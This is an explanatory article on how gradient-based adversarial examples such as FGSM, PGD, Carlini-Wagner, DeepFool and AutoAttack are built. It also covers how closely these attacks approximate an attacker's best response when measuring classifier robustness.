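# Gradient-based adversarial examples: how they are made and how close they come to an attacker's best response

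## What is an adversarial example, and what would the best possible attack be?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within stated limits, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The best-known examples are photographs with pixel changes that no person would notice. Spam messages, malicious programs and voice commands can also be altered to fool models. Most methods for finding adversarial examples use the gradient, which gives the rate at which the model's error grows as each number in the input changes. The attacker uses these rates to shift the input in a direction that increases the error. Researchers use these attacks mainly to measure how robust a model is. A weak attack can make a model look more robust than it is, so it matters how close gradient attacks come to the best possible attack.

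In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) use "adversarial example" for any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, whether or not it started from an ordinary one. Papers on gradient attacks mostly use the term more narrowly, for the result of making a limited change to an input that the model had classified correctly.

### Scores, loss and two gradients

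A classifier takes an input and returns a raw score, called a logit, for each possible class. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the class with the highest score is the model's prediction. Training also needs a loss, a number that is large when the scores fit the correct label badly. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct class. The loss is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1.

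A model's weights are its adjustable numbers, often many millions of them. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights has one entry per weight, and training repeatedly moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and takes the gradient of the same loss with respect to the input. That gradient has one entry per pixel value, and a small step along it raises the loss. The software that trains a network can also compute this gradient, because it already computes derivatives by working backwards through the layers, and one further step back reaches the input.

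*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of the field's first decade, describes the gradient as the direction in which the classifier's output varies most. Strictly, this is true only for very small changes to the image. Because the loss may curve, the gradient at the starting image gives little information about regions some distance away, so an attacker who wants the most harmful change overall has to search for it.

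### What the attacker may change

Images in CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset with ten classes, are in colour and measure 32 by 32 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image consists of 3,072 numbers. A computer stores each as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 to get values between 0 and 1. A perturbation δ is a list of 3,072 changes to add to the image. The perturbation set Δ contains every δ that the attacker is allowed, usually all those no larger than a budget ε.

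Whether one change is larger than another depends on the norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the biggest change to any single value, so with an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 8/255 the attacker can move all 3,072 values, each by up to 8 of the 255 steps. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark of robust image classifiers, set the CIFAR-10 budgets at 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2. These budgets allow quite different sets of changes. Within the ℓ2 budget, an attacker can shift one value by about 127 steps or every value by a little over 2. Moving every value by 8 steps gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget.

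Some limit is necessary because replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog is not an attack. The benchmark's budgets are meant to be small enough that the true label stays the same, but they are a convention, and other tasks need other limits. For example, someone who disguises a malicious program can change much of it, provided that it still runs and does its damage. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, defend the small-norm version as a minimum requirement. A model that fails against tiny pixel changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too, but passing the test does not guarantee that it will withstand them. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe robustness to such bounded changes as a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved.

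The description of an attack should also state what the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker can read the model's weights and so compute its gradients, while a black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing against white-box attackers because a defender should not count on the design staying hidden. Cryptographers publish their algorithms and keep only the keys secret for the same reason.

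### The attacker's problem and the defender's

With these pieces in place, the attacker's problem takes one line. For an image x with correct label y and a model with weights θ, find the δ in Δ that makes the loss L(θ, x + δ, y) as large as possible. This is the inner maximisation. The defender chooses the weights before the attack, so the sensible aim is to make that maximum small on average. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the two together in a formula that most later work has adopted:

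$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The formula reads from the inside out. For each image, the attacker picks the worst allowed change. 𝔼 is the average of the resulting losses over the data, and the defender looks for the weights that make this average smallest. Ordinary training uses the same expression without the inner maximum. An advantage of the formula is that it doesn't assume a particular attack. If the defender could bring the whole expression close to zero, no allowed change would fool the model except on a negligible share of inputs, however the attacker searched for one.

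Biggio and Roli warn against a common variant of the attacker's problem, which asks for the *smallest* change that causes an error. This variant is useful for studying how sensitive a model is. But an attacker who may change each value in an image by up to 8 steps has no reason to stop at 2, so a security test is more informative when it lets the attacker use the whole budget.

### Best response and worst case

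In game theory, a player's best response is the move that gives that player the highest payoff against a fixed move by the other player. Here the fixed move is the defender's finished classifier. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) defines the attacker's best response as the rearrangement of the data, within the budget, that maximises the classifier's expected loss. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one side gains whatever the other loses, so the attacker's best response is also the defender's worst case, and the inner maximisation describes both.

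Outside zero-sum games, the input that maximises the model's loss may not be the attacker's best response. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) gives the example of a fraudster who profits from stolen account details. That profit is not simply the reverse of the email provider's goal, which is to catch as much spam as possible while blocking almost no legitimate mail. Suppose the fraudster has two ways to rewrite a phishing message. The first gets the message classified as harmless with very high confidence but garbles the link, so nobody can click on it. The second barely gets past the filter but keeps the link intact. Maximising the filter's loss selects the first rewrite, but the fraudster can profit only from the second, so the second is the best response.

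Brückner and colleagues call the worst-case assumption "overly pessimistic" when the attacker's and defender's objectives are not exactly opposed. A guarantee against the worst case is still useful because it covers every attacker with the same allowed moves, whatever their goals, since none can do the defender more harm. But to get that guarantee, the defender may give up accuracy to prevent attacks that nobody would choose to make.

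An alternative is to model the attacker's losses. In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, Brückner and Scheffer (2011) have the defender commit to a spam filter first. The sender then sees the filter and picks the rewrite that minimizes its total loss, counting both blocked messages and the distortion that rewriting causes. The order of play matters because, as Gilmer and colleagues point out, a defender who moves second can collect samples of the attack and train on them, whereas the usual research setting has the defender go first and face any attack that might follow.

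The attacker's best response also depends on what the attacker knows, even when the payoff and allowed moves stay the same. Meunier and colleagues give a small example with points on a line. Half the data sits at 0 and is labeled "minus". The other half is labeled "plus" and is split equally between −1 and +1. The attacker may move any point by at most 1. The defender has two classifiers, one that labels points "plus" only above ½ and one that labels them "plus" only below −½. Each misclassifies a quarter of the data without an attack and all of it under attack.

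If the defender chooses between the two classifiers by tossing a fair coin, an attacker who sees the result still causes an error every time. An attacker who knows only the odds can still fool both classifiers on the "plus" points by moving them to 0, but has to guess which way to push the "minus" points, and either guess fails half the time. Against this second attacker, the error rate falls from 100% to 75%.

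### What a failed attack proves

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under *every* allowed change, which is hard to compute because there are so many possible changes. In the 32-by-32 image, a budget of 8 steps either way leaves each value with up to 17 settings, so the number of allowed images can reach about 3,780 digits. Some methods are faster than checking every image, but Croce and colleagues note that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method is fast in all cases.

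Random testing does not get around this. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails one time in a billion: a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a single failure. An attack searches for the failure on purpose, and its result is lopsided. A success produces an altered image that anyone can feed to the model and check. A failure shows that one search, with one set of settings, found nothing. Hence the inequality behind nearly every published robustness figure:

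**true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack ≤ clean accuracy**

A model's measured accuracy under attack is always an upper bound on its accuracy under the best possible attack, and a stronger attack can only bring the measurement closer to that true figure. The top model on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard that Croce and colleagues print with their benchmark has 92.23% clean accuracy. Its accuracy was 66.58% under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that counts an image as safe only if all four fail. An additional attack lowered that to 66.56%, so the true figure is 66.56% or less.

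A gap of 0.02 points is reassuring, but the gap can be far wider. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) reports two attacks on the same classifier of handwritten digits whose upper bounds differed by over 22 percentage points. Anyone who ran only the weaker attack would have overestimated the model's robustness. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) exposed the same problem in whole defences by successfully attacking seven of them. The problem now matters outside research too, because the EU's AI Act sets robustness requirements for high-risk systems, and *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns that a certification based on a poor attack may be invalid.

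Certified methods give a lower bound on robust accuracy by proving that no allowed change can alter the model's answer on a given image. The bound is the share of images with such a proof. Croce and colleagues left these bounds out of their benchmark because they are often far below the true robust accuracy, especially for models not trained for certification.

### Three questions to keep apart

When someone calls a gradient attack "close to optimal", the claim could be an answer to any of these:

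- Does the attack solve the mathematical problem, that is, does it find the allowed change with the highest loss?
- Does that mathematical problem match the game, with the right payoff, moves and knowledge for each side?
- Does the game match what real attackers do?

Answering one of these questions well does not answer the other two. The standard tool for the search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps and projects the result back into the set of allowed perturbations after each one. Mądry and colleagues reported strong evidence that PGD works well, but granted that nobody can be certain a given attack has found the most harmful example.

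Yet even a perfect search can miss an adversarial example if it maximises the wrong quantity. An attacker who only wants a wrong label has a payoff of one for an error and zero otherwise. That payoff is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient gives no direction, and attackers instead maximise a smooth surrogate loss such as cross-entropy. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can fail, using an example with ten classes. One allowed change gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one wrong class 0.09 and each of the other eight 0.10. The model still picks the correct class, and the cross-entropy is 2.21. Another allowed change gives the correct class 0.49 and a single wrong class 0.51. The model is now wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.71. An attack that maximises cross-entropy therefore picks the first change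 and fails, although the second would have succeeded. Robey and colleagues propose maximising a wrong class's score minus the correct class's score, using whichever wrong class gives the largest difference. This difference is positive exactly when the model misclassifies the input.

That repair does not make the game more like what real attackers do. Gilmer and colleagues describe people who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match and must evade an automated copyright filter. The viewers are on the streamer's side and will put up with cropping, a thick border or a camera pointed at a television, all of which far exceed a budget of 8/255. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, cite abundant evidence that real attackers rely on simple tactics. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) gives a practical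 reason for this in network intrusion detection, where outsiders cannot read a deployed detector's gradients and operators do not design it to answer outsiders' queries.

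## Why did gradients become the standard way to find adversarial examples?

People fooled classifiers for years before anyone used gradients to do it. Biggio and Roli trace the research to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, followed soon afterwards by Lowd and Meek, showed that a few edits could get a message past a spam filter. The filters they studied were linear, meaning that they added up a weight for each word in the message. A spammer who knew the weights could start by misspelling the most suspicious words and adding the most innocent ones.

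A nonlinear model has no such list of weights, because the effect of one feature depends on the values of the others, and for a time this seemed to protect it. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov tested a detector of malicious PDF files built on a nonlinear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that scores a new input by comparing it with selected training examples. Their most aggressive attack worked on only 0.025% of the malicious files, and they credited the nonlinearity. Biggio and Roli thought the attack failed because it was suited to linear models. They replaced the list of weights with the gradient, which shows how much each feature affects the score at the current input, and in which direction. For a linear model the gradient of the score is the list of weights, so the old spam attack is a special case of this method.

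### Two groups, two starting points

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) turned this idea into an algorithm in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*. It works much like PGD. It starts from a malicious file and takes small gradient steps, staying within a permitted distance, until the classifier's "malicious" score stops falling.

Biggio and colleagues tried the attack on 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDFs, describing each file by how often it contained each of about 100 keywords. The attack could only add keywords, because deleting an object from a PDF can corrupt the file. Against a linear SVM, 5 to 10 additions were almost always enough to evade detection. Nonlinear SVMs were somewhat harder to evade. Neural networks seemed much more robust, but this was because their scores were almost flat far from the decision boundary, so the gradient was close to zero and the search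 stalled. Adding a second term that moved the file towards known harmless ones got the search moving again, and many more files evaded detection.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, also found adversarial examples, but with a different aim. According to Biggio and Roli, they wanted to see what image classifiers had learned, so they looked for the smallest change that would alter a network's classification. They expected to see changes to the background or the object's shape, but the altered images looked the same as the originals.

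Their method looks for the smallest change r that makes the network assign a chosen wrong label l. That problem is hard to solve directly, so they traded the size of the change against the loss. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) restates their objective as:

$$\min_{r}\; c\,\|r\|_2^2 + L(\theta,\, x+r,\, l)$$

Every pixel value of x + r must stay between 0 and 1. The loss is for the *wrong* label, so the attacker wants it low. The constant c sets how heavily the size of r counts, and Szegedy and colleagues searched for the value that gave the successful image closest to x. For each value of c, they ran L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that uses the gradients from its recent steps to estimate how the function curves.

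They found a nearby adversarial example for every image on every network they studied. Two small networks for handwritten digits misclassified every image after targeted changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. But random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors on the same images, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on at most 5% of them.

### What a gradient costs

Both methods need a gradient at every step, which is practical because backpropagation computes the derivatives for all the input values in one forward pass and one backward pass. One backward pass is enough because the loss is a single number. The derivatives could also be estimated by nudging one value at a time and running the model again, but for a small colour image with 3,072 values, that would take 3,073 forward passes, one for the original image and one for each nudge.

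Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) estimate in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* that a backward pass takes about as long as a forward one. Computing the gradient therefore takes about as long as 2 forward passes, while nudging takes 3,073, roughly 1,500 times as many. The gap grows with the size of the image. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, but its gradient still takes about two passes.

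The same reasoning applies when features change only in whole steps, as keyword counts do. Biggio and colleagues point out that testing every neighbouring file would take many queries. They suggest choosing the neighbour whose change aligns best with the gradient.

### One step instead of many

L-BFGS still needed many gradients for each image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced this to one with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). They derived it by pretending that the loss is linear near the image. Write g for the gradient of the loss at x. Then for a small change δ:

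$$L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y) \;\approx\; L(\theta,\, x,\, y) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

The first term on the right is fixed, so the attacker wants the sum to be as large as possible. An ℓ∞ budget lets each δᵢ take any value from −ε to ε, whatever the other pixels do, so the attacker can maximise each term separately. The best choice is +ε where gᵢ is positive and −ε where it is negative:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$$

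This raises the linear estimate of the loss by ε times the sum of the |gᵢ|. The size of each gᵢ has no effect on the step, so a pixel that barely affects the loss moves as far as one that affects it a lot. Under an ℓ2 budget, the pixels share one limit on the total change, so the best change is proportional to the gradient and the pixels that affect the loss most move furthest.

For logistic regression, a linear classifier for two classes, FGSM finds the exact worst case. The model computes a score s = w·x + b. With labels y = +1 and y = −1, its loss is log(1 + e^(−ys)), which always rises as ys falls, so the worst change is the one that lowers ys most. Because the score is linear, ys can drop by at most ε times the sum of the |wᵢ|. The attacker achieves this by moving every pixel by ε in the harmful direction, which is the step FGSM takes. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a model that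 told handwritten 3s from 7s, and with ε = 0.25 the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

Many small pixel changes can add up to a large change in a model's score. Suppose a model has 3,072 weights, each of size 0.01, and an attacker can change each pixel value by at most 8/255. Changing one pixel value shifts the score by only about 0.0003 at most. FGSM changes every pixel value so that all the shifts are in the same direction, for a total of 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. If the model originally gives an image a score of 0.5 in favour of the correct class, which is a probability of 0.62, the attack lowers the score to −0.46 and the probability to 0.39, so the model misclassifies the image.

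Suppose instead that a coin toss decides the direction of each pixel's change. Every pixel moves as far as before, but their effects mostly cancel. The total effect has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.017. That is 55 times smaller than the effect of the sign attack, and it would leave the probability very close to 0.62.

FGSM is only an approximation for neural networks because they are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues found that it worked well. They tested it on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25. A softmax classifier, which computes a linear score for each digit, misclassified 99.9% of the altered images. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. This ε is large, about eight times 8/255, but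 Goodfellow and colleagues argued that MNIST pixels are essentially either ink or blank and that people can still read the altered digits easily. FGSM also took little enough computation to produce new adversarial examples throughout training, which had been impractical with L-BFGS.

### Does it work for the reason its inventors gave?

Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that adversarial examples sit in rare pockets scattered throughout the space of images, like the rational numbers among the reals. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, so many tiny changes to the input add up as they do in logistic regression.

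They had some evidence for this. As they moved a digit further along the FGSM direction, the maxout network's scores changed in nearly straight lines, and the wrong answer persisted over a wide range of distances instead of ending quickly, as it would have in a pocket. They also thought that linearity could explain why one model's adversarial examples often fool another, since models trained on the same task would learn similar weights. When the maxout network and the softmax classifier both misread an altered digit, their wrong answers matched 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the maxout network and a much less linear type of model.

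Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, found a gap in the argument that small changes to many pixels add up. More pixels let an attacker shift the score further, but the score itself also grows, so the ratio of the two stays the same. They enlarged the 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and trained a linear SVM on each version. The change per pixel needed to fool the model on 99% of the digits was about the same for both.

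They also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. In every image the left half is random noise, and the right half is black for one class and white for the other. A linear SVM learns to ignore the noise, so an attacker can change its answer only by turning the right half grey, which anyone would notice. A linear classifier therefore has adversarial examples only when its decision boundary passes close to the data. According to the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), small adversarial changes are possible for linear classifiers when the score is much smaller than the length of the weight vector. The attack in the worked example above also depended on a small score, and would have failed if the image had scored 2 instead of 0.5.

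A second criticism is that trained networks may not be linear over the distance that an attack covers. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network is exactly linear within each of a huge number of small regions, but its slope can change at every border between them. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) presented an algorithm that finds every border along a straight line. They found many borders between an image and its FGSM version, usually more than along a random direction. On one of their two datasets, the median ratio of the two counts was 1.36 for ordinarily trained networks.

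They conclude that this falsifies the linear explanation, though they concede that counting borders is a stricter test than the explanation requires, since a border hardly matters if the slope is almost the same on both sides. So they also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the way, and found an average error of more than 250%. This result is more damaging because it means the gradient FGSM uses describes the network poorly even a short distance away.

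FGSM can still work when the linear approximation is inaccurate, however, as long as the loss rises in the direction of the step. In *How Local Is Local Enough?*, Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026) measured a related error in image encoders, the networks that turn an image into the features a classifier uses. In random directions, the linear prediction was usually off by more than 10% before the average pixel change reached one level on the 0-to-255 scale.

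Szymkowiak and colleagues then looked at ODIN, a method for detecting unfamiliar images, which moves each image one small step along the sign of a gradient. The score moved in the predicted direction in at least 97.8% of images, but the typical change was only 31% to 64% of the predicted size. A gradient can therefore reliably predict the direction of a change while overestimating its size. ODIN's step is about a twentieth of an 8/255 budget, so the prediction could be less accurate for a full-sized attack. They also warn that a method's success does not show that its linear prediction was accurate.

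Some evidence favours the linear account. *Feature Averaging* (2024) cites theoretical studies in which networks with random, untrained weights are approximately linear and have abundant adversarial examples. Melamed and colleagues tested trained networks over full attack budgets and found that a linear approximation tracked the class scores closely. But all their networks had been trained for robustness. This seems to matter, because *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports that robust models deviate from local linearity about 100 times less than an ordinary one.

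Part of that difference may exist only because robust models respond less to any change. In the encoders Szymkowiak and colleagues tested, adversarial training made the predicted response much smaller but did not extend the distance over which the prediction held. Szymkowiak and colleagues measured internal features, while Melamed and colleagues measured class scores, so their results are hard to compare directly.

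The linear explanation is therefore incomplete at best, and for ordinary networks its central assumption looks wrong at the scale of a typical attack. Gradient attacks don't depend on that explanation. If one large step falls short because the slope has changed, the attacker can take a smaller step, compute a new gradient with two more passes through the network, and continue. Repeated steps help DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly treats the classifier as linear and steps to the predicted boundary. Szymkowiak and colleagues found that its first step changed the label in only 8.5% to 39.4% of images, depending on the model. After further steps, the total change to the image was typically within 0.6% of the shortest change in the same direction that would alter the label.

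### Attacks that need no gradient

An attacker can also search by trial and error, submitting altered images and keeping the changes that help. Square, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, works this way and makes up to 5,000 forward passes per image. A gradient attack of 100 steps needs 100 forward and 100 backward passes, which is 25 times fewer than Square's maximum.

For robust image classifiers, the extra work of a trial-and-error search seems to gain little. Melamed and colleagues tested nine such classifiers with a gradient attack that chose its target classes more carefully than AutoAttack does. Without any trial-and-error search, it succeeded on every image where AutoAttack had succeeded, and on a few more. The search is still a useful check because it can succeed where the gradient is close to zero, as the gradient was in the PDF experiment.

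The other alternative is transfer. The attacker trains a substitute model, uses its gradients instead of the target's to make an adversarial example, and submits that example to the target. Biggio and colleagues trained substitutes on just 100 PDFs, labelled with the target's outputs, and evaded the target almost as often as when they knew everything about it.

Transfer can be much weaker than that. Szegedy and colleagues trained two digit classifiers of the same design on separate halves of the data. Examples that fooled the first network every time fooled the second only 5.9% of the time, although enlarging the changes from about 0.06 to 0.1 raised this to 43%. Someone who has the weights would normally attack the model directly, so transfer is more useful to outsiders who cannot see the weights, and against models such as decision trees that have no usable gradient. It can also expose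 a defence that merely hides its gradients. Biggio and Roli cite defensive distillation, which later researchers broke by attacking a smoother substitute.

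## How do the iterative attacks work, and what does each choice change?

PGD recomputes the gradient after every small step, so it can change direction where FGSM's single step cannot. A problem with only two numbers shows what this gains. Suppose an attacker may set δ₁ and δ₂ anywhere between −1 and 1 and wants to maximise this loss:

$$L = \delta_1 + \delta_2 - 1.5\,\delta_1^2$$

The gradient is (1 − 3δ₁, 1). Raising δ₂ always increases the loss, but raising δ₁ increases it only up to ⅓. Beyond that, each further increase subtracts more through the squared term than it adds through the first term. The true maximum is therefore at (⅓, 1), where the loss is about 1.17.

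At the origin both entries of the gradient equal 1, so FGSM jumps to the corner (1, 1), where the loss is only 0.5. PGD, starting from the origin with steps of 0.25, gets much closer:

| Step | δ₁ | δ₂ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.13 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.16 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.13 |

By the second step δ₁ has passed ⅓, so its gradient is negative and the third step moves it back. The fifth step would take δ₂ to 1.25, outside the limit, so PGD returns it to 1. After that δ₁ alternates between 0.25 and 0.5 for as long as the attack runs.

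### What happens in each step

On an image, PGD repeats a single update:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\Delta}\big(\delta_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_t)\big)$$

Here g_t is the gradient at the current altered image, α is the step size, and Π_Δ is the projection, which moves a point outside the perturbation set to the nearest point inside it.

The attack usually starts from a random point in the set, because the gradient at the original image may be close to zero and because different starts can lead to different peaks when the loss has several. The rest of the attack is deterministic, so repeated runs differ only in their starting points. An evaluator can restart the attack several times and count the image as broken if any run succeeds, but each restart requires a full run. Restarts don't help in the two-number problem, which has only one peak. Mądry and colleagues found that runs from different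 starts tended to end at similar losses on real images too.

As in FGSM, the sign makes the length of the step independent of the size of the gradient. Multiplying the loss by 0.001 would make raw-gradient steps a thousand times shorter but leave sign steps unchanged. Under an ℓ2 budget, attacks get the same benefit by dividing the gradient by its length. But the sign also discards useful information about the gradient's size. If each step were 0.25 times the raw gradient, δ₁ would go to 0.25, then 0.31, then 0.33, and settle at the peak.

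Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, point out that taking the sign of the gradient is the same as dividing each entry by its current size, and that such methods may fail to converge even on convex problems. They instead divide by a running average of past sizes, and prove that this version converges on convex problems. But a neural network's loss is not convex, and the gains they report are mainly in transfer to other models, so their work does not show that white-box attackers should stop using the sign.

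Projection is easy for the common norms. Under an ℓ∞ budget, PGD clips the change to each pixel to the range from −ε to ε. Under an ℓ2 budget, it shrinks the whole change to length ε if it is too long. In both cases it keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) note in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* that most other measures of distance have no such projection formula, so PGD can't be used with them. They adapted a general-purpose solver that doesn't need one, and it performed about as well as AutoAttack on the usual norms.

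Frank-Wolfe methods avoid projection in another way. They find the allowed point where the linear estimate of the loss is highest and move only part of the way there. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the point they move toward is the corner FGSM would jump to. *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025) compared several versions with PGD on three types of model and two datasets. The simplest version lowered accuracy most in every case. The more elaborate versions did worse, possibly because they changed too few pixels.

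PGD normally stops after a fixed number of steps, and the last point is not always the best. For example, a six-step run on the two-number problem reaches a loss of 1.16 after step five but ends at 1.13. A program can avoid losing the better point if it stores the best one found so far. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attack programs, reports that many don't do this.

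### The most harmful change or the smallest one

PGD is a fixed-budget attack, which means it looks for the highest loss within a given ε. Minimum-norm attacks look for the smallest change that causes an error. Suppose that in the two-number problem the model makes a mistake once the loss reaches 1. A fixed-budget attack that searches well ends near (⅓, 1). A perfect minimum-norm attack would stop at (⅓, 0.83), where the loss is 1 and the largest change is 0.83. FGSM fails with any budget because the loss along its diagonal never rises above 0.67.

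The smallest adversarial change for each image gives the model's robust accuracy at every budget ε, since an image is safe at ε if its smallest adversarial change is larger than ε. A fixed-budget attack can give the same information if it is run repeatedly at different budgets. Cinà and colleagues start with a small ε and double it after a failure or halve it after a success until the smallest successful ε lies between two tested values. They then repeatedly halve the interval between those values. They allow ten runs, so each run gets only a tenth of the computation.

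The best-known minimum-norm attack is by Carlini and Wagner, who presented it in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Like the L-BFGS attack, it trades the size of the change against a term for success. For a target class t, it minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

where Zᵢ is the logit for class i. The function f is the lead of the strongest other class over the target. It falls as the target catches up and stops falling once the target is ahead by κ, so from then on the attack can improve only by making the change smaller. Carlini and Wagner set κ to 0. A larger κ gives a more confident mistake and usually needs a larger change.

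The attack also keeps pixel values within limits without a separate constraint, by optimising a free variable w and setting each pixel to ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1. If the constant c is too small, the attack keeps the change too small to reach the target class, and if c is too large, the change is bigger than necessary. The software library ART, documented in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), uses binary search to look for the smallest c that works, running another full optimisation for each value it tries.

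DeepFool needs no such constant. Take a classifier with two classes and a score s that is positive for the correct one, and write g for the gradient of s. If the classifier were linear, the shortest way to bring s to zero would be

$$r = -\frac{s}{\|g\|_2^2}\,g$$

which has length s/‖g‖₂. A score of 0.6 and a gradient of length 3 would put the boundary 0.2 away. DeepFool takes this step, recomputes s and g, and repeats. With more classes, it makes the same estimate for each wrong class and heads for the nearest boundary. As *Unifying Bilateral Filtering and Adversarial Training for Robust Neural Networks* (2018) describes it, the attack ends as soon as the model misclassifies the image. This makes it fast, but it does not go back to look for a shorter route.

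### Which quantity to maximise

Cross-entropy is the usual loss for PGD, although a high cross-entropy does not guarantee a wrong label. An alternative is the difference of logits that Robey and colleagues propose, the highest wrong logit minus the correct one. The difference-of-logits ratio (DLR) divides this by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\max_{i\neq y} Z_i - Z_y}{Z_{(1)} - Z_{(3)}}$$

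Suppose the correct class has a logit of 5 and the two wrong classes have 3 and 1. The difference is −2, the ratio is −0.5 and the cross-entropy is about 0.14. Multiplying every logit by 10 changes neither the prediction nor the ratio, but the difference becomes −20 and the cross-entropy drops to about two billionths. With a large enough multiplier, the computer rounds the gradient of the cross-entropy to zero and the attack stalls, although the model is no more robust.

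No single attack is strongest on every model. In *SDM*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared PGD on cross-entropy with a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack held to the same budget. Against a CIFAR-10 network trained with standard adversarial training, both caused errors on about 56% of images at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Against a network trained with a variant called MART, Carlini-Wagner reached 53.7% and PGD 48.5%. With an ℓ2 budget of 1.0, the order on MART reversed, with PGD at 60.4% and Carlini-Wagner at 48.6%.

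Two attacks with equal scores can succeed on different images. On the first of those networks, PGD fooled the model on 1.84% of images where Carlini-Wagner failed, and Carlini-Wagner fooled it on another 1.57% where PGD failed. Running both attacks therefore finds more errors than running either alone.

### What Auto-PGD and AutoAttack automate

Of PGD's settings, the step size most often spoils a run. Large steps cross the set quickly but overshoot, as in the two-number problem, where steps of 0.25 can never bring δ₁ to ⅓. Halving the step to 0.125 once the attack starts to alternate would take δ₁ to 0.375 and the loss to 1.164, less than 0.003 below the maximum.

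Auto-PGD (APGD) adjusts its own step size, so the user chooses only the number of steps. It splits those steps into an exploration phase and an exploitation phase, with checkpoints that get closer together as the run goes on (*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, 2026). At a checkpoint, it reduces the step size if the loss has not improved enough, as *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* (2026) explains in a study of attacks on automated peer review. Auto-PGD also uses momentum, which carries part of the previous movement into the next step, so that one erratic gradient has less effect on the attack's direction.

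AutoAttack also takes the choice of attack out of the user's hands. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), Croce and Hein combined four:

- Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, run once
- Auto-PGD on a targeted form of DLR, run against nine target classes
- FAB, a minimum-norm attack that also works by repeated linear approximation, run against nine target classes
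- Square, the trial-and-error search

Each gradient run has 100 steps, so an image that survives every attack has withstood 1,900 gradient steps and the Square attack. The targeted runs cover all nine wrong classes on CIFAR-10, but nine of the 999 on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

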